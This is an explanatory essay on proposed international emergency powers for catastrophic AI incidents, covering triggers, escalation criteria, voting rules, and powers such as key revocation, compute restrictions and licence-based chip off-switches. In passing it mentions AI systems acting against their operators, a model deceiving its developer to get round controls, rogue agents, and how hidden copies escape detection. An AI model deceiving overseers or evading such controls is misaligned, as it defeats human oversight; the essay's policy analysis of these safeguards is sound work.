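# Emergency Powers for an International Response to Catastrophic AI Incidents, and the Supermajority Vote to Use Them

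## What an AI emergency is, and who could respond to one today

Emergency powers are powers that a body may use only while a declared emergency lasts, under a shorter procedure than its normal one. Many national constitutions include them for wars and natural disasters. Since 2023, several researchers and research groups have proposed an international body with similar powers for emergencies that involve artificial intelligence (AI). It could order the shutdown of an AI system, or restrict the computing power the system runs on, in many countries at once. No such body exists, and the proposals differ on who should sit on it, what it could order and how it should vote. If every member has to agree, one government can hold up the response while the harm spreads, but if only a few votes are needed, the body may respond to a false alarm by shutting down systems that hospitals and businesses depend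 on.

A catastrophic AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or is about to cause, mass harm that crosses borders. The cause can be misuse (people direct a working system to do damage, such as breaking into computer networks), malfunction (the system does damage that nobody intended) or loss of human control (the system carries on with something its operators are trying to stop). These can look much the same from the outside, at least in the first hours, and even the involvement of AI may at first be an inference. After an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the country's benefits, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools and that investigations were still open, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

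That attack hit one department of one country and falls well short of the definition, as do nearly all recorded AI incidents. Emergency powers are meant for the few most severe incidents. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference with contributors from Chinese and foreign universities and companies, puts documented AI incidents at about 400 in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. That count includes privacy breaches and opaque decisions as well as security failures, so it is weak evidence about catastrophes. The report also cites more relevant figures from the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Of 11,079 cyber incidents between July 2023 and June 2024, 322 (about 3%) affected more than one member state, and presumably only a small part of those did serious harm.

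Consensus and supermajority voting come up in almost every proposal. Under consensus, a decision stands only if no member formally objects. A member that stays silent does not block it, whereas strict unanimity requires every member to vote in favour. A supermajority is a voting threshold above one half and below unanimity, such as two-thirds. On a council of fifteen states, one objection blocks a decision under consensus, while under a two-thirds rule ten votes carry it even if the other five states object.

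### An invented case

The following case is invented, but no part of it needs technology that does not exist.

A company headquartered in country A sells access to a large AI model, which it runs in data centres in countries A, B and C. One morning, hospitals and power companies in several other countries lose control of their networks. Hospital staff cannot open patient records, and grid operators cannot see parts of their systems. Investigators trace much of the hostile traffic to the company's model, which is running in all three countries.

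Some of the traffic comes from machines the company does not run, which may mean that somebody has a copy of the model, or only that a second group of attackers has joined in with ordinary tools. Nobody knows whether a customer ordered the attacks or the model began them during some other task. It is also unclear how many more networks the intruders have entered but not yet damaged.

Thousands of customers, some of them hospitals, also use the model for legitimate work, so switching it off would cause harm too. A council of fifteen states, including A, B and C, holds emergency powers and must decide what to do.

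### Why one country may not be able to stop it

The company runs some of the copies itself, and customers reach them through an application programming interface (API), the connection over which one program sends requests to another. Large online services commonly shift traffic to another site when one site fails. If B's government ordered the data centre on its territory to stop, the model might therefore keep answering the same requests, including the attackers', from A and C, in which case the order would protect very little. The shutdown would work only if it happened in all three places at about the same time.

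A company that hosts its own AI model can cut off access worldwide, because it controls every connection to the model. Judit Bayer, a Hungarian academic, builds a plan around this in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*. She argues that developers increasingly host powerful models instead of releasing them as software, so somebody can cut off access without coercing a state. If the company holds every copy and is willing to close the service, an international order is unnecessary, and its home government can press it to act. The case for international powers rests on situations where the company refuses or is unsure, its home government protects it, or copies have got out of its control.

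Copies of a model outside the developer's control are harder to stop. A trained model consists of its weights, which are files of numbers, and anyone with those files and enough suitable chips can run it without any link to the developer. Such copies come from weights that the developer has published or that someone has stolen. Revoking a customer's access does not stop them. Bayer acknowledges this, listing unregistered APIs and private systems that never connect to the public network among the ways around API control. Stopping a copy requires finding the machine it runs on, and the state where the machine is located normally has the authority to enter the building or cut the power.

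Some drafters therefore propose regulating the hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation concerned with the dangers of very capable AI, published a draft treaty of this kind in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes software as considerably harder to monitor and regulate than nuclear weapons, whereas AI chips pass through a few companies. NVIDIA designs most of them, and TSMC makes them with machines from ASML. The draft would require states to gather any cluster larger than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

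This would help a good deal to prevent the training of new models, which is MIRI's aim, but it would help less in the invented case. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A single server with eight H100s can run some very large models, so a stolen copy could run on hardware below the cut-off, in a building inspectors don't know about. A council that wanted to stop it would depend on whichever government had jurisdiction there, and that government might not be a member.

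### What governments had in place by December 2026

Governments and companies have made or planned three arrangements relevant to an AI emergency. None gives anyone the authority to order a shutdown across borders.

The closest thing to an emergency mechanism is a channel for communicating about AI incidents that the United States and China have agreed to set up. The two governments agreed to this, and to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirms both agreements from the Chinese side. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that neither government had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is President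 Trump's preferred term for any AI.) On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries planned to establish, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

If the channel works as intended, and A and B in the invented case are the United States and China, each could quickly warn the other. This would be useful because a government that sees foreign servers attacking its hospitals might otherwise mistake the incident for an act of war. But a warning would not oblige the other side to act, and the channel would not include C or the countries under attack.

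The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from the same month, is an agreement between President Trump and six American companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord At The White House?*). On 3 December the companies accepted deadlines to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

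Those controls are partly meant to keep models from entering digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways", which is close to what goes wrong in the invented case, so they make such a case less likely if they work. The milestones do not cover what happens if prevention fails, such as who may tell a company to withdraw a model or how fast it must comply. The signatories are all American, so the accord would not apply to a developer in Europe or China.

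Britain's plan is the most international of the three and the least advanced. Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, and Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office lists four aims: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good. Under the first, people should be able to tell when an AI system "is going wrong and step in". If the compact included an emergency power, it would fit under this aim, but the text so far leaves open who would step in, and on whose authority when the system runs abroad.

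Its prospects also depend on Washington. The headline of a Euronews article from 19 November 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, shows the gap between the two largest AI powers. A government that opposes global rules might still accept a narrow procedure for emergencies, but the current administration seems very unlikely to sign an agreement that lets an international body switch off American data centres.

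So if the invented case happened this month, the response would come from the company, the governments of A, B and C acting under their own laws, and any joint action those governments could agree on by telephone. The UN Security Council could in principle bind every state, if none of its five permanent members vetoed the decision. Binding authority over AI infrastructure is growing mainly inside individual countries. For example, Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would, within Britain only, bring data centres under its security rules and require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

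### Who has proposed what

The oldest and most drastic of the main proposals is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October 2023). It proposes a consortium of states that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and leaves aside whether governments would accept this. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) also gives MAGIC an emergency role, with monitoring, alarms, and a "kill switch" for halting AI development or withdrawing a model from use. Regulators would test the kill switch in regular drills.

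A year later, *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposed a treaty body under the United Nations. The body's executive council would normally decide by consensus but could use emergency powers by a two-thirds vote. Joel Christoph of the European University Institute prepared the report for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

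Bayer's 2025 plan has the same abbreviation as Christoph's and almost the same name, but she proposes a quite different body. The European Union would start it, and its members would include companies, researchers and civil society groups as well as states. For emergencies, it would have a rapid-response unit and a scientific crisis board, both able to convene within hours.

Two draft treaties aim to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The earlier one, the ISIA draft, accompanied Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft's fifteen-member council would decide most matters by simple majority. The MIRI agreement of November 2025 would start with only the United States and China, and both would have to agree on every council decision. However, the head of its technical body could change key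 limits alone for up to thirty days.

The World Internet Conference report, also from November 2025, is a set of recommendations, not a draft treaty. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. The report calls for a global AI safety system centred on the United Nations, on the grounds that national rules cannot contain risks that cross borders.

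All of these would take years to build. Christoph allows five to seven years from the first legal work to full operation, so a start in 2027 would produce a working organisation between 2032 and 2034. MIRI's staff sketch a series of smaller steps towards their agreement, because they do not expect governments to adopt it straight away. In the first step, the United States and China promise not to use AI against each other's critical infrastructure and begin tracking the chips on their own territory. The second step sets up secure channels between senior officials, such as the one the two governments announced in September 2026. Verified limits on training come next, followed by a treaty.

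## Deciding that an emergency exists

Before a council can use emergency powers, somebody has to establish that an emergency exists by confirming that a set condition, called the trigger, has been met. A loose trigger raises the risk of false alarms (acting when there was no emergency), and a strict one raises the risk of missed emergencies. Drafters can base the trigger on an amount of confirmed harm, a list of specified events, or the judgement of experts.

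### Numbers, lists and judgement

A treaty could borrow its threshold for an emergency from the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It creates no emergency powers, and an analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency. The number 50 is not special, since an earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to another analysis for the Assembly.

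A numerical threshold like this is hard to interpret loosely, which should reassure governments that worry about abuse. But counting victims takes time. On the first morning of the invented case, some patients will probably come to harm, but nobody could yet show that more than 50 had. SB 53's definition also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so an attack using a smaller model would not count, however many people it hurt.

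The EU AI Act sets a much lower threshold. It defines a "serious incident" as a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares the two laws and finds that most of their reporting duties begin only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. The only incident SB 53 covers before harm occurs is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

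Drafters can make harm thresholds quicker to apply by counting things that are visible within hours. Under the EU's rules for financial firms, known as DORA, a computer failure is "major" if it affects a critical service and crosses thresholds such as 100,000 clients affected, a duration of 24 hours or an impact in two member states. An AI treaty could similarly count hospitals offline or homes without power.

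With a list, certain events count whatever the harm so far. Under the World Health Organization's rules, states must report any case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza. For other diseases, officials answer four questions, on how serious and how unusual the event is, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Two "yes" answers oblige them to notify. (Declaring an international health emergency is a separate step.)

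Gomez and colleagues would treat AI events in this way when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the harm it leads to. Stolen model weights fit these conditions well, because the developer may notice the theft but can't see what the thieves do next. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists the choice between precautionary and purely reactive incident management as contested. For emergency powers, though, a purely reactive trigger seems hard to defend, since a shutdown order does the least good after the damage is done.

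Expert judgement can cover an event that nobody foresaw when the treaty was written. But companies and governments cannot know in advance what will count as an emergency, and the decision depends heavily on who the experts are and what evidence they get to see.

### Eight questions to ask about an incident

The framework that Gomez and colleagues built combines all three approaches. It is meant to decide when an AI incident needs an international response. Assessors work through eight criteria in order:

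1. **Was AI a cause?** Assessors record their confidence as high, medium or low, and drop the incident only if they are reasonably sure AI played no part.
2. **Is the system in scope?** The framework adds no exclusions of its own but defers to those in existing law, such as the EU AI Act's exclusion of military systems.
3. **Has a listed event happened?** There are three: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of a dangerous model's weights, without confirmed containment; and a developer's lack of confirmed ability to correct or shut down a system. Any of them means immediate escalation.
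4. **Is the incident part of a pattern?** Assessors group incidents that share a root cause. The time window is about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a similar use or affected group, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. **How bad is the harm?** Assessors first check that the harm falls in a recognised category (5a), then score it from 1 to 5 (5b). Level 4, "severe", is enough to escalate.
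6. **Does containing it require international coordination?** Confirmed harm in two countries is enough. So is harm that is still spreading across borders, if stopping it requires action abroad.
7. **Does permanent damage in one country have consequences in others?**
8. **Was it a near miss?** This applies if the harm would have reached level 4 and the same failure could affect other developers or countries.

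The framework has three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means that the incident requires international coordination, "alert" means that other countries should get a warning or help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. The two published versions of the framework differ on when to escalate. In the full flowchart, level 4 harm leads to escalation even if it all occurs in one country, whereas the shorter workshop paper also requires the harm to spread across borders. An emergency clause should follow the workshop paper, because a disaster inside one country is normally for that country to handle.

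The team then tried the framework on ten incidents.

| Incident | Outcome | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored espionage using Anthropic's Claude Code | Escalate | Level 4 harm to infrastructure in several countries |
| Sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's Grok | Escalate | Spread to at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
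| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Spread across borders, with deaths |
| AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Hazard if repeated at scale |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military exclusion |
| Alleged failure to report a user before a Canadian school shooting | Discard | AI not a cause |
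| Russian influence campaign | Escalate | Level 4–5 harm as a group of incidents |
| Russian effort to plant propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Level 4–5 harm |

The framework worked best on sudden, severe events with a traceable AI role, such as the espionage campaign. The military case was probably the most serious of the ten, but the exclusion removed it at the second question. Gomez and colleagues suggest recording such cases and referring them elsewhere. They also raise the idea of a "hold for investigation" status for cases like the ricin plot. The framework would have escalated that case immediately if investigators had confirmed that AI helped.

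Scoring severity proved difficult. The chatbot harms have a combined score of 4 in the results table but score below 4 in every category in the discussion. The difference matters because escalation becomes automatic at level 4. If one research team with months to work scored the same harms inconsistently, national delegations with opposing interests would presumably disagree more.

### Why existing rules miss incidents

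Gomez and colleagues blame four design patterns for missed incidents, including the requirement for confirmed harm, discussed above, and the practice of assessing incidents one at a time. At the peak, Grok users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, but each image might score only 2 or 3, so a rule applied to single images would never have triggered a response.

Some legal tests are also too hard to apply in a hurry. To use the EU's fundamental-rights category, a developer would have to know which obligations apply, what would breach each one, and how a breach would show up in its data.

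The last pattern affects the proposed framework too. Most rules assume an event with a beginning and an end, but some harms are ongoing. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Harm like this crosses borders and keeps spreading, so it always meets the sixth criterion. The proposed remedy comes from banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed an agreed level. For AI, that would require agreed categories of harm and continuous monitoring, neither of which exists yet.

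The test is weak evidence that the framework would work in practice. Its designers chose the ten cases, applied the criteria and judged whether the results were right. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently, and they propose exercises with governments and companies as a next step. The ten cases also cannot be used to estimate how often the framework would raise a false alarm. That would require running it on a large random sample of ordinary incidents.

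"Escalate" is a sensible threshold for calling governments together, but it is much too low for an emergency clause that allows shutdowns. Five of the ten incidents reached it, and few people would argue that any of the five justified an international order to switch off data centres.

### The Christoph plan's crisis levels

The Christoph plan relies mainly on judgement. Its council could use emergency powers when AGI systems "display dangerous behaviors" or when unauthorised development threatens global safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that performs intellectual tasks at or above human level across many fields.) Christoph sorts crises into three levels:

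- **Level 1 (severe):** existential risks that require immediate global action.
- **Level 2 (high):** serious but contained threats that require a regional response.
- **Level 3 (moderate):** significant anomalies that require investigation and possibly intervention.

A level 1 crisis automatically brings together a committee of council members, technical experts and other stakeholders. Christoph writes that each level has "specific activation criteria", but the plan does not set them out, either in the section on emergency powers or in the outline of the treaty. The technical appendix gives thresholds, such as 1,000 petaflop-days of computing for a training run, but they determine which projects need monitoring and would not help a council tell one level from another.

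In the invented case, the attack on hospitals and power companies in several countries is probably not existential, so it falls short of level 1. It isn't contained, so level 2 does not fit, and it is far more than an anomaly. Country A, where the company is based, could also argue that the model is not AGI and that the council has no right to discuss it. Even if the members agreed on a level, the plan does not specify which powers go with it. They would have to settle all this during the attack, so the levels are not usable as written.

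More detailed criteria would help, but having fewer levels might help more. The UN-led system for humanitarian disasters also had three levels until 2018, when a reform replaced them with a single yes-or-no decision based on scale, urgency, complexity, capacity and the risk of failure. Delegates can still disagree, but about one boundary instead of several.

### Narrow or broad

A narrow trigger does not cover emergencies its drafters failed to foresee. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in American share value within fifteen minutes, though researchers still dispute the cause. Something similar could happen among AI agents from different companies, even if no weights had been stolen and every developer could still shut down its own system. None of the three listed events would have occurred, so a council limited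 to that list could not act.

A broad trigger, by contrast, is too easy to meet. Almost any capable model does something that could be called dangerous, so a group of states could use the Christoph wording to take a competitor's product off the market. A trigger that covered continuing harms, such as those to chatbot users, would be even worse because the emergency would never end.

A reasonable compromise is to separate calling the meeting from using the powers. A listed event, or a credible report of anything comparable, would require the council to meet. To issue an order, the council would have to find that an AI system was causing, or was about to cause, mass harm in more than one country, that national action could not stop it in time, and that the order would probably reduce the harm. This leaves room for new kinds of incident without treating every alarming model as an emergency.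 But somebody would have to make those findings quickly.

### Who certifies the facts

No single party has all the evidence about an incident. The affected state sees the harm, the developer sees what its model did, and the state that hosts the servers can inspect them. Developers generally have the best early information but the least incentive to report it. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic built the model, detected and investigated the attack, and published the findings, but outside researchers could not verify the main claims. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems and came to light only through national intelligence and investigative journalism.

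An affected state can reliably certify that its hospitals are offline. It is less reliable about the cause, particularly if it is in a dispute with the country where the model runs, and it might want to hide how badly its power grid is failing. The council could vote on the facts, but a member could then deny them to protect its own company. Scientists have less reason to deny the facts, but governments would probably appoint them, and they can assess only the data they are given.

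Christoph's Scientific Advisory Board would have a rapid response team on duty around the clock, but the board's role is advisory. A stronger version would require the board to issue a written finding, with a stated level of confidence, before the council voted. The board would certify what had happened, and the council would decide how to respond. This requirement would give scientists something close to a veto, which a company could exploit by withholding its logs. To counter this, the treaty could let the board assume the worst about anything a company refuses to disclose.

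Gomez and colleagues apply a similar rule to permanent harm, starting from the worst case that fits the evidence and revising it later. This makes sense for calling a meeting, because an unnecessary meeting does little harm. It is less suited to ordering a shutdown, because cutting off a model that hospitals rely on can also do permanent harm. The board would need to estimate the harm from the shutdown as well as the harm from the incident.

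Some of this work can happen before any incident. A shared format would make reports from different countries easier to compare, and the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers one with 29 criteria. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises decision-makers to define emergency criteria and powers in advance, along with the evidence they will publish. If an incident may have a foreign connection, officials should also exchange limited evidence through a prearranged technical channel before anyone publicly assigns blame.

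### The invented case, question by question

The traffic investigators traced to the company's model is enough to meet the first criterion, with medium confidence. The second should also be met. But if the treaty copied the EU's military exclusion and the attacker turned out to be a military unit, the procedure might end there.

The third criterion is the hardest to apply. Nobody knows whether the attackers have a copy of the weights, and the question about theft can be answered only "yes" or "no", without the confidence levels used for the first criterion. The question about control is worded more cautiously, since it requires a developer to have *confirmed* ability to intervene. The company has this ability over its own servers but not over any copy it can't find. An emergency clause should specify what happens when the answer isn't yet known.

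Suppose the assessors answer "no" and continue. The attacks involved the same model and happened on the same morning, so they count as one incident under the fourth criterion. The harm to infrastructure is clear. The espionage campaign scored 4 for breaking into similar targets, so an attack that disables them should score at least 4. The outcome is "escalate".

The result does not depend on the severity score. If A's delegates disputed the score, the sixth criterion would give the same result, because harm is confirmed in several countries. Deaths in the hospitals might also satisfy the seventh. The eighth, on near misses, would matter only for networks the intruders had entered but not yet damaged.

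It would be less clear that morning whether the incident qualified under the two existing laws. Proving that it had met SB 53's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion would take days, perhaps longer. Under the EU definition, lawyers could argue about whether the disruption was "irreversible" if engineers expected to restore the networks by the weekend. The eight criteria would get the council into session sooner, but they would not establish whether a shutdown would stop the attacks.

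## The powers a body could hold

A council could issue orders much milder than the shutdown that discussions of AI emergencies tend to focus on. It could demand a company's records, send inspectors, require a fix, cut off particular customers, suspend research or a release, freeze payments, or restrict compute (the specialised chips and data centres that AI systems need). Milder orders do less damage if the alarm is false. In the invented case, some of them would also work faster than a shutdown.

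### What the proposals list

- Christoph's council could order the immediate shutdown of high-risk AGI systems, restrict access to compute globally, impose emergency patches or controls, and coordinate the international response.
- The World Internet Conference report recommends a joint mechanism for suspending hazardous research and development, restricting financial flows and the spread of technology, and halting dangerous deployments.
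- Bayer's organisation would keep a register of the APIs that give access to high-risk models. It could strike an API from the register, revoke access keys, or put an offender on a public list.
- Miotti's "kill switch" covers halting development and withdrawing a model from use. A companion draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would oblige every member state to build and regularly test the capacity to do this.
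- The full text of the MIRI agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let its technical body pause a training run, or a whole class of them, if monitoring shows worrying behaviour.
- *Article XII* of the ISIA draft starts with trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It goes on to cyber operations, seizure of chips and military action against AI hardware.

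All six proposals include a way to stop the development or use of a dangerous system. Christoph, Miotti, Bayer and the World Internet Conference would allow a model already in use to be withdrawn, which is the power that matters most in the invented case. The proposals agree less on other powers. Only Christoph lists emergency patches, and only the World Internet Conference and the ISIA draft mention freezing money or assets. The ISIA draft gives its strongest measures to individual states, which would act first and face the council's review afterwards. These measures are therefore closer to a right of self-defence than to a power of the council.

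All six put information and inspections under their ordinary monitoring rules rather than on their emergency lists. This seems like a mistake, because those rules mostly cover declared sites and scheduled reports. The lists are also vague about who would carry out an order. A treaty binds states, so the council would normally address its orders to governments, which would then instruct the companies on their territory.

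### Information, inspectors and fixes

In almost any emergency, the council should first demand information from the developer. The developer would have to hand over, within hours, the account details behind the hostile traffic, a list of every data centre running the model, and any evidence that somebody has copied the weights. It would also be forbidden to delete its logs. The council could make a similar demand of cloud providers about customers who rent large numbers of chips. It can withdraw a demand at any time, but officials will still know any trade secrets they have already seen. The MIRI agreement addresses a version of this problem by giving staff supervised access to training data, with a log of who looked at what, and by forbidding inspectors to take storage devices away.

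In the invented case, the company could probably match much of the traffic to particular customers on the first day. That would help to settle whether a customer ordered the attacks, and much else depends on the answer. But the company has no records of what a stolen copy does on someone else's machines. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise in which a simulated committee of senior US officials responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Its report on the exercise, *Infinite Potential*, identifies attribution of the attack as a key need for shaping the international response.

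Inspectors can check a company's claims. Their order would name the site, the rooms and records they may see, and what they may copy. *Article X* of the ISIA draft allows "challenge inspections" of suspected sites on credible information. The MIRI agreement suggests that a team should be able to reach any large chip cluster within 12 hours from at least one international airport, not counting the time to assemble the team. Inspectors would arrive too late to help on the first morning unless they already worked at the site. *Article IX* of the ISIA draft would place auditors permanently in selected high-risk organisations, mainly to watch for banned research, and they could also report on an incident within minutes. Inspectors in A, B and C could later confirm that the company's own copies were off, but they could not rule out a hidden copy.

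An order to fix a system might require the developer to block a type of request, tighten identity checks, or remove the model's ability to run programs on other computers. If only the developer hosts the model, the developer has to make the change, though a cloud provider can filter the network traffic around it. Engineers can quickly reverse a change of settings, but software patches are riskier. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals and airlines. The World Internet Conference report cites that outage in its discussion of risks that spread across borders. An emergency order should therefore specify the result and leave the method to the engineers, who should test a patch on a small share of users first if there is time.

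The company in the invented case could stop the model from operating hacking tools for any customer it hadn't verified. This would probably slow the attackers, although they might find a wording that gets past the filter. It would also take the tools away from unverified security teams trying to clean up the damage. It wouldn't affect downloaded copies, because whoever runs them can ignore the update.

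### Withdrawing access to a hosted model

Access to a hosted model depends on keys, which are long passwords that identify each customer's software. An order to cut off access could cover particular keys, a class of customers, a country or everyone. The company carries out the order by revoking the keys, and if it refuses, the cloud provider can disconnect the company's servers. Restoring access is technically as easy as cutting it off, which makes this the most reversible of the powers that directly stop an attack.

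Companies and regulators already restrict access to data and AI services on a small scale. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of responses to real incidents, describes how Microsoft revoked an access token after its AI researchers accidentally exposed internal data. It also describes how Italy's data protection authority temporarily ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data in 2023. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after changing its privacy information and controls. A national block like this protects people in one country from a service, but it is a poor defence against attackers, who can connect from elsewhere or disguise their location with software.

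Bayer's plan would make revocation international. An earlier version, *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025), left enforcement to member states, which could use audits, licences or cloud companies' contracts. Bayer argues for controlling APIs rather than data or algorithms, which people can create, copy or steal. The argument is reasonable for hosted models, but people can steal model weights too. Leaving enforcement to states also brings back the problem of getting several of them to act together.

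In the invented case, I think the best early order would revoke every key behind the hostile traffic in all three countries and stop the company from accepting new customers for a few days. Nearly all the hospitals would keep their service. If the attackers turned out to have spare accounts, the council could limit access to verified customers. Even that might not keep them out, because they control some hospital networks and may have taken the hospitals' keys. The company would have to issue new keys by telephone or in person, which would take time with thousands of customers waiting.

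### Suspending research or deployment

An order to suspend research would name a project and the work that must stop, which in practice mostly means training runs. If the developer refuses to pause a run, its cloud provider can cut off its access to the chips. Developers regularly save partly trained models, so a paused run can usually resume with little lost work, although idle chips are expensive. An order to suspend deployment would forbid a new release or a wider rollout.

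The draft treaties are most precise about training. Miotti's treaty would require each state to show that it can stop a run before, or immediately after, it passes 10^24 computing operations. The MIRI agreement would ban new training runs above that limit and monitor those above 10^22. By MIRI's calculation, a cluster of 16 H100 chips, the largest the agreement would leave unmonitored, needs about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A secret project on that scale could therefore train small models but not competitive ones, at least with 2025 algorithms.

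Research that needs little computing is harder to suspend. Article VIII of the ISIA draft would restrict work on better training methods, on training across scattered computers, and on more efficient chips. Researchers keep their knowledge even if a government closes their laboratory and forbids publication.

Neither kind of suspension would help much on the first morning of the hypothetical case, because the attackers are using a model that already exists. Suspension would matter more if the company were about to release a more capable version or if investigators suspected that the model was helping to train its successor.

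### Freezing money

A freezing order would name people, companies or accounts, and governments would instruct banks and payment firms to block their transfers. The aim is to stop attackers, or an AI system acting on its own, from renting more servers. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) similarly describes containment as cutting a runaway system off from what it needs to survive and spread. The system may still exist after containment, as long as it can no longer operate freely.

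Banks can release frozen money, but a business that has missed its payroll may not recover. The order also does not reach servers the attackers have already paid for, computers they have hijacked, or cryptocurrency they hold themselves. To complement it, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests strong identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance hiring sites, so that a rogue system has trouble getting resources in the first place.

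In the hypothetical case, a freeze would probably take days to have an effect. The payment records could be useful much sooner, since they might show who opened the hostile accounts. The council could get them with a simple demand for information.

### Restricting compute

Christoph's phrase "restricting compute access globally" could mean several things. Chip makers could stop deliveries, which affects only future capacity. Cloud providers could refuse to rent chips to a named customer, or cap the size of the jobs they accept. States could make data centres turn chips off. A cloud provider can restore a customer's access within hours, though interrupted work may be lost. A worldwide restriction would disrupt medical research, weather forecasting and every other use of the same chips, so an order should name the customers, workloads or sites it covers.

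Much of the necessary technology exists. In July 2025, Barnett and two colleagues at MIRI rated how ready the measures for a halt were. They saw no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or imposing controls there, but judged that gathering chips into declared sites would take significant effort. Controls built into chips, software controls and restrictions on consumer computers received the lowest rating, which meant that no working prototype existed. These judgements were preliminary and came from researchers who favour a halt, but they did not rate their preferred tools generously.

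Finding the chips is a separate problem. The MIRI agreement's drafters consider sites with more than 100,000 H100s hard to hide and think intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A stolen copy of the model in the invented case might need eight. It would still be worth ordering cloud providers to look for suspicious customers among those renting such servers, but a thief who owned the hardware would escape the search.

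### Chips that need several parties' approval

Some researchers want to build the restriction into the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that unlock a set amount of computing. When a licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its operator obtains another.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would control some simple operation that the chip needs, such as addition. It would work like this:

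1. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero and refuses to work.
2. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to whoever issues licences.
3. The issuer signs the number with a secret digital key and returns it as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the block stops again.

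Each licence works with only one random number, so an owner can't reuse an old licence. The design's main advantage is that it needs no "off" signal, which might never reach a chip in an unknown building without an internet connection. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would add only 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Several parties could share control of the licences. Petrie suggests requiring a set number of independent parties to cooperate to use the key, to guard against its theft. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a stricter version for training runs, in which the chips start only after every party approves the workload.

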